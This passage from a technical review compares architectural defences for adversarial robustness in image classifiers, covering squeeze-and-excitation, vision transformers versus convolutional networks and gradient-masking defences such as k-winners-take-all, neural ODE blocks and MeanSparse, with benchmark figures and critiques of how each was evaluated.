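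Peng and colleagues then combined the better stem, squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation with their preferred width-depth ratio. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 39.78% to 46.26% for a ResNet-101 and from 42.00% to 48.94% for a network twice as wide. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with images from a diffusion model improved from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 38.73% on CIFAR-100.

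### The disagreement over squeeze-and-excitation

*Squeeze-and-excitation* lets a network adjust the strength of its channels for each image. The module averages each channel over the whole feature map and passes the averages through two small layers. The first layer reduces the *C* channel averages to *C*/*r* values, where *r* is the *reduction ratio*. With 160 channels, that leaves 40 values at *r* = 4 and 10 at *r* = 16. The second layer turns these values into a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the module multiplies the channel by that number.

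The module added two points of robust accuracy in the ImageNet test, but Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it made networks less robust on CIFAR-10. They suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly, so they added a direct connection around it. A channel that the module would have multiplied by *s* is now multiplied by 1 + *s*. The new multiplier stays between 1 and 2, so the module can no longer switch a channel off. This *residual* version improved robustness consistently across networks of different sizes.

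Peng and colleagues proposed that the disagreement comes from the reduction ratio, *r*, which was 4 in their work and 16 in the CIFAR-10 study. They trained WideResNets with ratios from 2 to 64 and found that robustness fell as *r* rose, but the module made the network worse than the baseline only when *r* was above 32. The ratio therefore affects how much the module helps, but it does not fully explain why the module did harm in the CIFAR-10 study. Differences in training or in the position of the module may also play a part.

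### The robust residual block

The residual version is one part of the block that Huang, Lu and colleagues designed. Starting from the standard *basic* block, which has two 3 × 3 convolutions, they made the following changes:

- **Bottleneck.** A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution processes them, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them again.
- **Aggregated convolution.** The 3 × 3 convolution becomes four parallel ones, each working on part of the channels.
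- **Hierarchical convolution.** The channels form eight groups, and the output of one group feeds into the next, so the block combines detail at several scales.
- **Residual squeeze-and-excitation.** The modified module adjusts the channels.

They also place batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, which greatly improved the basic block and helped the bottleneck slightly. The table adds the four changes in order to a network the size of a WideResNet-70-16. All versions use the same TRADES training and roughly the same number of weights and operations:

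| Block | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56.78% | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 57.49% | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| + aggregated convolution | 57.50% | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 59.48% | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 60.48% | 57.78% | 29.91% |

The total gain on CIFAR-10 is 3.3 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and hierarchical convolution contributes the most. Since the networks are almost the same size, this is good evidence that design affects robustness. However, the bottleneck was better than the basic block only in large networks, and adding aggregated convolution to the basic block reduced robustness.

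### Modules that amplify or suppress activations

Other researchers keep the blocks unchanged and insert a module that rescales their outputs. For each image, CAS and CIFS (both 2021) suppress the channels that seem to respond to the attack. FSR (2023) is meant to recover useful information from such features instead of discarding it. FPCM (2023) adjusts the balance between fine detail and coarse structure in the features.

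Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a module called A3, published in June 2026. It selects some of the channels in the last block and computes:

$$q=\frac{\ln(1+s_{\text{selected}})}{\ln(1+s_{\text{all}})}$$

Each *s* is the total size of the activations in those channels. The module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − *q* and the others by *q*. If the selected channels account for 100 of a total of 1,000, *q* is 0.67, so the selected channels shrink to 33% of their size and the others to 67%. During training, a second version of the module amplifies the channels instead. Two additional losses train the network to classify better with the attenuated activations than with the amplified ones, and to give similar scores to clean and attacked images. After training, the network uses only the attenuating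 version.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested the modules on a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Module | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| FPCM | 85.51% | 49.92% | 46.14% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
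| A3, switched off after training | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

CAS and CIFS improve robustness under PGD but reduce it under AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and 2.4 of the 3.0 remain when its module is switched off. Most of the real improvement therefore comes from how the module and its losses affect training, and the rescaling itself mainly makes PGD less effective.

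Gonçalves and colleagues found none of the usual signs of gradient masking, but they did not design an attack for A3. For example, they could have created attacked images with the module switched off and tested them with it on. The baseline is also weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18, more than A3 achieves here. On a WideResNet-34-10, A3 raised robust accuracy from 48.18% to 51.62%, slightly below the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues obtained by tuning weight decay.

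Another module from June 2026 replaces the final layer of an already robust network. An ordinary final layer scores each class by multiplying the image's features by a set of weights. The new module instead measures the distance between the features and a typical example, or *prototype*, of each class. Wang (2026) argues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that distances are less sensitive than ordinary scores to small changes in the features. The module builds the prototypes from averages over the training data and from the original layer's predictions on the current batch of images.

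Wang tested the module on four CIFAR-10 networks. He reports that it raised the robust accuracy of the strongest one from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. On ImageNet, it added two points to a network that already used MeanSparse, another add-on that alters activations. The module involves a hard choice between classes, and Wang acknowledges that this masks gradients. He therefore attacked the original network and a smoothed copy of the new one, transferred the resulting images to the real module, and also ran Square Attack. These attacks may miss weaknesses that a more direct one would find. The prototypes also depend on the other images in the batch, so an attacker who controls several of them might have another way to change a prediction.

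## Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Smooth activations, new stems and new blocks modify a convolutional network, whereas a *vision transformer*, or ViT, replaces the convolutions altogether. It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*. Its layers then use *attention*, which updates each token with information from all the others, weighted by their estimated relevance, while a convolution combines only neighbouring pixels. A ViT also keeps the same number of tokens throughout, instead of shrinking its feature maps from stage to stage. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter is the network's size (S, M, B, L, H or g, from smallest to largest) and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

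### The early claims

In most early comparisons, researchers attacked networks trained on clean images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs were more robust than convolutional networks and attributed this to ViT features containing less high-frequency information (fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel). Size alone did not explain the result, because a ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16.

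Other researchers disagreed. According to the review in *MIMIR* (2023), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found ResNets more robust than transformers of the same size under the single-step FGSM attack, but less robust under PGD. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) lists several other studies that found the two types of network about equally vulnerable.

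Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the comparisons in favour of transformers were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with a ViT-B (about 86 million). The networks also differed in training data, training length and augmentation. Bai and colleagues therefore compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

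With ordinary training, DeiT-S scored 22.1% against AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.001, compared with 17.8% for the convolutional network. This limit is only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale. At the usual limit of 4/255, both networks scored 0%, so the transformer's advantage made no difference.

### Adversarial training removes most of the difference

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with a single-step attack and tested them at 4/255:

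| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation normally used in transformers, removed the whole difference in robustness. Bai and colleagues describe this as giving the ResNet the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. The ResNet could not use the rest of the recipe, because it collapsed when trained with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and strong augmentation made its training unstable. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe lowered its robust accuracy under PGD by 8.4 points. The two networks were therefore not trained identically, and the experiment shows only that a convolutional network can match a transformer of similar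 size when each uses a recipe that suits it.

The tie also depends on the threat model. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested the GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under two limits that neither network was trained against. One caps the Euclidean length of the whole change at 2, which lets an attacker move four colour values across their full range or every value by about 1.3/255. The other caps the sum of all the changes at 75. Under the Euclidean limit, robust accuracy was 41.40% for the transformer and 18.16% for the ResNet. Under the limit on the sum, it was 21.82% and 3.90%.

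Augmentation explains the difference in some other kinds of robustness. When an attacker pasted four textured patches onto an image, covering up to a tenth of it, the clean-trained DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet-50 19.7%. But the transformer had trained with CutMix, which also pastes parts of images over each other. When the ResNet trained with CutMix and RandAugment, another augmentation, it reached 52.4%. However, the transformer scored nine points higher on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, and Bai and colleagues attribute most of its advantage on such unfamiliar images to attention.

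*RobustART* (2021) found almost the opposite. With aligned training settings, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial changes but less robust to natural noise. However, "aligned" can mean different things, because a training recipe that works for one type of network may fail for the other.

### Getting transformers to train robustly

When Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S adversarially with its usual strong augmentation, it reached only about 4% robust accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Images that were both heavily augmented and adversarially perturbed were too hard for it to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised robust accuracy to about 44%.

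In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2023), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal instead used lighter augmentation throughout. According to Singh and colleagues, the recipe's only augmentations are random crops, flips and colour changes. It also raises the attack limit gradually at the start of training and uses a large weight decay. The main network was XCiT, a hybrid that combines attention with convolutional elements. Its three sizes reached 41.78%, 45.24% and 47.60% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

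Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a plain ViT-S and a ConvNeXt-T, a modern version of the ResNet that borrows several ideas from transformers. With the same number of epochs and attack steps, the ViT-S reached a robust accuracy of 37.88%, the smallest XCiT 41.78% and the ConvNeXt-T 44.40%. The ConvNeXt-T, which is fully convolutional, was the most robust, although it was slightly larger than the others.

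Singh and colleagues found a way to use strong augmentation from the first epoch. They started adversarial training from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images. Its low loss on clean images makes the early stages of adversarial training easier. The table follows a ViT-S and a ConvNeXt-T as they added one change after another. Both networks have a convolutional stem, and the attack is AutoAttack at 4/255:

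| Training | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| + start from a clean-trained network | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| + strong augmentation | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.1% | 49.5% |

Training added about 14 points to the transformer and 12 to the ConvNeXt, while the two architectures differ by at most 3.5 points in any row. The transformer is more robust in the second row and the ConvNeXt in the third, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on where they stopped. The transformer seems to need longer training before strong augmentation helps it.

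### Why the stem matters

A standard ViT has a *patch stem*, which converts each 16 by 16 patch into a token in one linear step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a *convolutional stem* of four convolutions, each followed by normalisation and a GELU activation. Each convolution halves the width and height, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as the patch stem produces. ConvNeXt uses 4 by 4 patches, so its new stem needs only two convolutions. The change increases the ViT-S from 22.1 to 22.8 million weights and leaves the ConvNeXt-T at 28.6 million, so extra capacity can hardly explain the effect.

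The results below are for 300 epochs of training against the 4/255 limit alone. The isotropic ConvNeXt is an intermediate design that handles tokens as a ViT does but uses convolutions instead of attention:

| Network | Stem | 4/255 per value | Euclidean length 2 | Sum of changes 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
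| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The convolutional stem adds between one and four points under the attack used in training, but 10 to 13 points under each of the other two. The larger gain is about the same whether the rest of the network uses attention or convolutions. Part of the gain could come from the extra 100 epochs of clean training that the networks with new stems had before adversarial training, but the stem also helped all three networks when training started from random weights. InternImage normally has a convolutional stem, and replacing it with a patch stem left the network's robustness at 4/255 unchanged but made it more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

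One possible reason for the gain, suggested by earlier work, is that a convolutional stem makes ordinary training of a ViT more stable and less sensitive to the optimiser and other settings. This may also help adversarial training, which is harder. A second possible reason is the adding-up effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described. A patch stem combines all 768 colour values of a 16 by 16 pixel patch at once, whereas a convolutional stem combines fewer values at a time, with normalisation and an activation between steps. Neither reason explains why the gain is much larger under unseen attacks, which Singh and colleagues leave as an open question.

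The pattern was similar in larger networks. After 250 epochs, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 56.1% at 4/255, compared with 54.7% for a ViT-B with a convolutional stem. The ViT-B was more robust to both unseen attacks, with 56.3% versus 49.1% under the Euclidean limit and 32.1% versus 23.3% under the limit on the sum. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. The choice depends on whether the defender knows which kind of attack to expect.

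### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Transformers did much worse on datasets smaller than ImageNet. Fine-tuning the largest robust XCiT on CIFAR-10 gave 57.58% robust accuracy, and fine-tuning Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B gave 58.17%. By then, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images had reached 70.69%.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that earlier transformers failed on small datasets because they overfitted. They trained ViTs on the same 50 million images from the EDM diffusion model that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for that WideResNet. They divided each CIFAR-10 image into 256 tokens, using patches only 2 pixels wide. They trained with the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack, and used averaged weights for the final network.

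| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16, modified by Peng and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
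| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 2,000 epochs, the ViT-B/2 was 0.6 points more robust than the standard WideResNet and 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. It has less than a third of the weights and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the WideResNet. This is good evidence that the transformer is more efficient, but its lead in robustness is small. Wu, Song and colleagues set β, the TRADES penalty on unstable predictions, to 3 after comparing several values on the test images. With the WideResNet's β and label smoothing, the ViT-B/2 reached 71.07% robust accuracy, which cuts the lead to 0.4 points.

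On CIFAR-100, the ViT-B/2 and the WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs (42.74% and 42.67%), although the transformer's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A ViT-L/2 trained for 6,000 epochs reached 44.07% robust accuracy.

The final CIFAR-10 network has a much larger lead, mostly because longer training added 2.8 points to the ViT-L/2. Based on the speeds that Wu, Song and colleagues report, training it for 10,000 epochs took about 16 times as long as training the ViT-B/2 for 2,000 epochs on the same hardware. No WideResNet in their main table trained for more than 2,400 epochs.

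The WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% robust accuracy, is a closer match for training length, since by their account it also trained for 10,000 epochs. They leave it out of the table, partly because its training images were not public, but compare it with the ViT-L/2 in their discussion. The transformer is 1.3 points more robust despite having fewer weights and training on fewer generated images of slightly lower quality. However, its score of 74.97% would have put it first on RobustBench, where the WideResNet-94-16 still led in April 2026, so the benchmark offers no independent support for the result.

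### Testing the optimiser and the share of generated images

The transformers used a newer optimiser, Lion, instead of the *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) usual for WideResNets. To check whether this explained their lead, Wu, Song and colleagues exchanged the optimisers:

| Network | Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | SGD | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Lion | 92.47% | 67.42% |
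| ViT-B/2 | SGD | 75.06% | not reported |
| ViT-B/2 | Lion | 94.35% | 71.31% |

Lion made almost no difference to the WideResNet, so the optimiser alone does not explain the ViT's lead. The ViT failed with SGD, but it might do better with tuned settings. Wu, Song and colleagues adjusted Lion's settings for the WideResNet after its training became unstable, but they trained the ViT with SGD at the WideResNet's learning rate and did not adjust it.

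They also varied the share of generated images in each batch. These runs used a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs, with robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, so the figures are not comparable with those from AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

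Without generated images, the transformer loses 17 points of both clean and robust accuracy compared with the best mixture. Wu, Song and colleagues note that 90% generated images was best for the ViT and 80% for WideResNets, and take this as a sign that transformers need more data. This is weak evidence, because accuracy differs by only a quarter of a point between the two shares. Their main experiments used 80%.

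### Training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained much larger transformers on up to about a billion web images. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by splitting training into two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images, typically 112 by 112 pixels, usually with a one-step attack. It then trains briefly on 224 by 224 pixel images with a three-step attack. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using small images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%.

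Web images have captions instead of class labels. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore used the text half of a model of the type known as CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The text half stays fixed, and the image network learns to place each attacked image near its own caption. For a batch of *n* images with vectors *vᵢ* and captions with vectors *tᵢ*, all of length 1, the loss is:

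$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

The first term is small when caption *i* matches its own image better than the other images in the batch, and the second is small when image *i* matches its own caption better than the other captions. The constant τ, which the network learns, controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The attacker changes the images to raise this loss.

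Larger transformers needed more training data to noticeably improve robustness. When trained on ImageNet alone, a ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust under PGD than a ViT-L/16. When training also used ImageNet-21K, a related collection of about 13 million images, the difference grew to 2.2 points.

The amount of data also changed which architecture did better. Both types used the same two-stage recipe, and robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD at 4/255:

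| Training images | ViT, clean / robust | ConvNeXt, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (size B) | 73.0% / 52.5% | 73.9% / 54.2% |
| ImageNet and 400 million web images (size L) | 80.5% / 62.2% | 77.9% / 58.5% |

ConvNeXt is 1.7 points more robust with ImageNet alone, and the ViT is 3.7 points more robust with the web images. This fits a common explanation that convolutions have the importance of neighbouring pixels built in, which helps when data is scarce, while transformers have to learn such patterns but are less restricted by them. The comparison is not conclusive, because the networks in the second row are also larger. Wang, Li and colleagues also chose the recipe by testing it on a ViT, and its small images may suit that architecture better. They could not train a Swin transformer with this recipe, because its final feature maps became smaller than its attention windows.

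The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The best earlier robust accuracy was 59.6%, from a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet with about a twelfth of the computation. The ViT-g/14 was also robust to the unseen attacks, with an accuracy of 70.4% under the Euclidean limit and 46.7% under the limit on the sum. Both networks are transformers, so the type of network cannot explain most of the ViT-g/14's 11-point lead.

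Robust networks trained at a more ordinary scale still score well below 71%. In June 2026, Wang re-tested four published ImageNet networks before adding his distance-based final layer, and the two best reached 58.5% and 58.3%. He did not include AdvXL, and his 5,000 test images were a different sample from the one used for the 71.0% figure. However, sampling differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points.

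## Which architectural defences hold up under stronger attacks?

An attacker can compute accurate gradients through every layer of an ordinary convolutional network or transformer. New training objectives and extra training images change only the weights, so the attacker can still do this. An architectural change alters the function the attacker has to differentiate, so it can cause gradient masking even if its designer did not intend it.

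Discontinuous, random and iterative layers each introduce one of the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. An attack on an iterative layer may also be stronger if it uses an intermediate state instead of the final one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023) studied equilibrium networks, which repeat one layer until its output settles, and found that the strongest attack used states from about the middle of the iteration.

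In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure while classifying. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. Four were less robust than the networks they were built on, and the slowest defence took 518 times as long to classify an image.

Three architectural defences on RobustBench lost robust accuracy when someone tried a further attack. The second column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence, where the leaderboard lists it:

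| Defence | Without the defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The neural ODE block and MeanSparse both seemed to improve a strong network under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack each network scored lower than it had without the defence.

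### k-winners-take-all: a discontinuous activation

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to deprive the attacker of gradients. They replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the *k* largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

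In their main tests, *k* was 10% or 20% of the layer's outputs.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, 3.00 and 2.99, and keeps only the larger one. The next layer subtracts the second output from the first, which gives 3.00. If an attacker raises the second output by 0.02, to 3.01, the layer keeps that one instead, and the result jumps to −3.01. ReLU would keep both outputs, so the result would move only from 0.01 to −0.01. In a deep network, a jump like this also changes which outputs are largest in later layers.

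Training still works because a weight update changes the set of largest outputs for only a few images at a time, and the loss averages over many images.

Xiao and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this activation kept 50.7% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 43.6% for ReLU. When Tramèr and colleagues examined the loss near clean images, they found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. Altering an image by 0.1% or less was enough to reach another plateau. The gradient describes only the current plateau, so PGD found adversarial examples mostly by chance.

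Their attack averages the gradient over a wider area:

$$g(x)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_i),y\big)$$

Each δ<sub>i</sub> is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, and *M* is 20,000. The average smooths out the jumps and shows the overall direction in which the loss rises. After 100 steps of this attack, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy was 0.16%. The attack needs about two million gradients per image.

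The original tests missed this mainly because the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and the only black-box attack was a *transfer attack*, which makes adversarial images for one network and tries them on another. The ResNet-18 kept 73.4% accuracy on adversarial images made for a different type of network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence of robustness.

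RobustBench lists a different network with this activation, a DenseNet-121. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack and another run of APGD-CE reduced it to 7.40%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which used ReLU and plain adversarial training, reached 44.04%, so the new activation probably made adversarial training much less effective. Tramèr and colleagues also found in several defences that a network does not learn to resist stronger attacks if the attack used in training cannot find adversarial examples reliably.

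### A neural ODE block: an iterative layer

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make small changes fade away inside the network. An ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features, *z*(0). A *neural ODE*, a layer defined by a differential equation, then changes these features continuously until time *T*:

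$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt}=f_\theta\big(z(t)\big)$$

A residual network does something similar in separate steps, since each block adds *f*(*z*) to *z*.

At an *equilibrium* point, *f*(*z*) = 0 and the features stop changing. The equilibrium is stable if nearby features move back towards it. For example, a single feature with *dz/dt* = −2*z* has an equilibrium at zero. After time *T*, a disturbance of size *d* shrinks to *de*<sup>−2*T*</sup>, so by *T* = 5 only about 0.005% remains. With many features, the equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of *f*, has a negative real part. Controlling eigenvalues directly takes a lot of computation, so Kang and colleagues used a simpler sufficient condition. Each diagonal entry of the matrix must be negative, and its magnitude must exceed the sum of the other entries' magnitudes in its row.

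They also fixed the final layer so that the directions representing different classes are as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the cosine similarity between any two directions is −1/9. This is meant to keep the equilibria of different classes apart.

The stability result covers only small disturbances to the features near an equilibrium and does not limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a small change to the image. If the attack has already moved the features close to another class's equilibrium, the ODE may move them even closer. Training also imposes the stability conditions only on average over the data, so they may fail for a particular image. The ODE can also hide the weakness, because it shrinks the attacker's gradient by the same factor as the disturbance.

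Kang and colleagues considered that gradients through the ODE might be unreliable. They added their block to a network trained with TRADES, used AutoAttack to generate adversarial images against the network without the block, and tested the full defence on those images. They reported 57.76% robust accuracy, up from 53.69% without the block.

Croce and colleagues found a flaw in this transfer test. AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. The TRADES network resisted the attack on more than half of the images, so most images in the transfer test were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops working on an image as soon as the predicted label changes, so the altered image may be barely across the first network's decision boundary, and a slightly different network may still classify it correctly.

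They instead ran APGD for 100 steps on every image, using three different losses, and kept the images with the highest loss. On 1,000 test images:

| Limit | TRADES network alone | With ODE, AutoAttack transfer | With ODE, APGD transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per colour value | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The same kind of transfer attack produced the 64.20% on RobustBench, 2.4 points below the score of the network without the ODE block. The attack works well here because both networks share nearly all their layers, so the attacker can use the clean gradients of the original network and ignore the ODE.

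### MeanSparse: flattening features near their average

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed an operator that goes before each activation function in a network that has already been trained adversarially. One pass over the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. The operator then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

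$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if μ = 0.5, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, the operator turns every value between 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.5. An attacker who moves a feature from 0.45 to 0.55 therefore doesn't change the output. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the image, so removing their variation reduces clean accuracy only slightly. But the operator amplifies changes that cross the edge of this range. A shift from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.61, about five times as much as it would without the operator.

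It lowered the clean accuracy of the WideResNet-94-16 by less than 0.1 points and raised its AutoAttack score by 1.57 points. Inside the flattened range, however, the operator has a gradient of zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, so they ran two further tests on a ResNet-18. One was Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The other was an adaptive version of PGD that penalises changes to any feature lying in the flattened range, so that the attack acts through the other features:

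| α | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | Adaptive attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% | 57.37% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% | 60.30% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% | 61.52% |

The adaptive attack was only slightly stronger than ordinary PGD and weaker than a standard attack in the same paper. At α = 0.20, APGD with two losses reduced accuracy to 50.37%, three points lower than the adaptive attack did. The penalty may partly explain the adaptive attack's weakness, because it discourages the attacker from pushing a feature across the edge of the flattened range, where the output jumps. Square Attack was weaker still, so its results provide little evidence about the worst case.

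The attack behind RobustBench's correction replaces the operator with a smooth function in the backward pass only, a technique Athalye and colleagues had developed for filters. This gives the attacker a useful gradient for the flattened features too. Combined with APGD, it reduced the WideResNet-94-16's robust accuracy to 73.10%, 0.6 points below that of the original network. On the modified WideResNet-70-16 of Peng and colleagues, robust accuracy with the operator was 2.1 points below the original.

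Amini and colleagues also reported gains of about two points on CIFAR-100 and two and a half on ImageNet. They measured these gains only with AutoAttack, so the same doubt applies.

### The oscillatory network of 2026

The leading entries on RobustBench all use adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) instead train an oscillatory network called AKOrN on clean images only. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly three points above the leading entry, using about 1/358 of its training computation. The network is iterative and random, so the standard AutoAttack does not apply to it directly.

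AKOrN represents features as *oscillators*, which are vectors **x** of length 1 with *N* coordinates. With *N* = 2, each oscillator is a point on a circle. The network repeatedly updates each one:

$$\Delta \mathbf{x}_k=\Omega_k\mathbf{x}_k+\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_k}\Big(\mathbf{y}_k+\sum_{j}J_{kj}\mathbf{x}_j\Big),\qquad \mathbf{x}_k\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf{x}_k+\gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_k}{\|\mathbf{x}_k+\gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_k\|}$$

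The matrix Ω rotates the oscillator, and the weights *J* pull the oscillator towards or away from its neighbours. The term **y** comes from the image. The projection keeps only the part of this pull that turns the oscillator, and the division restores its length to 1. The main network has three blocks with three updates each, and the oscillators start in random positions. Habibi and colleagues suggest that neighbouring oscillators can correct one another when an attack disturbs only some of them.

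The network first learns without labels, by predicting the features of one altered version of an image from another, and then trains on labelled clean images. A ResNet-50 with the same kind of pre-training had 0.17% robust accuracy, so pre-training alone does not explain the result.

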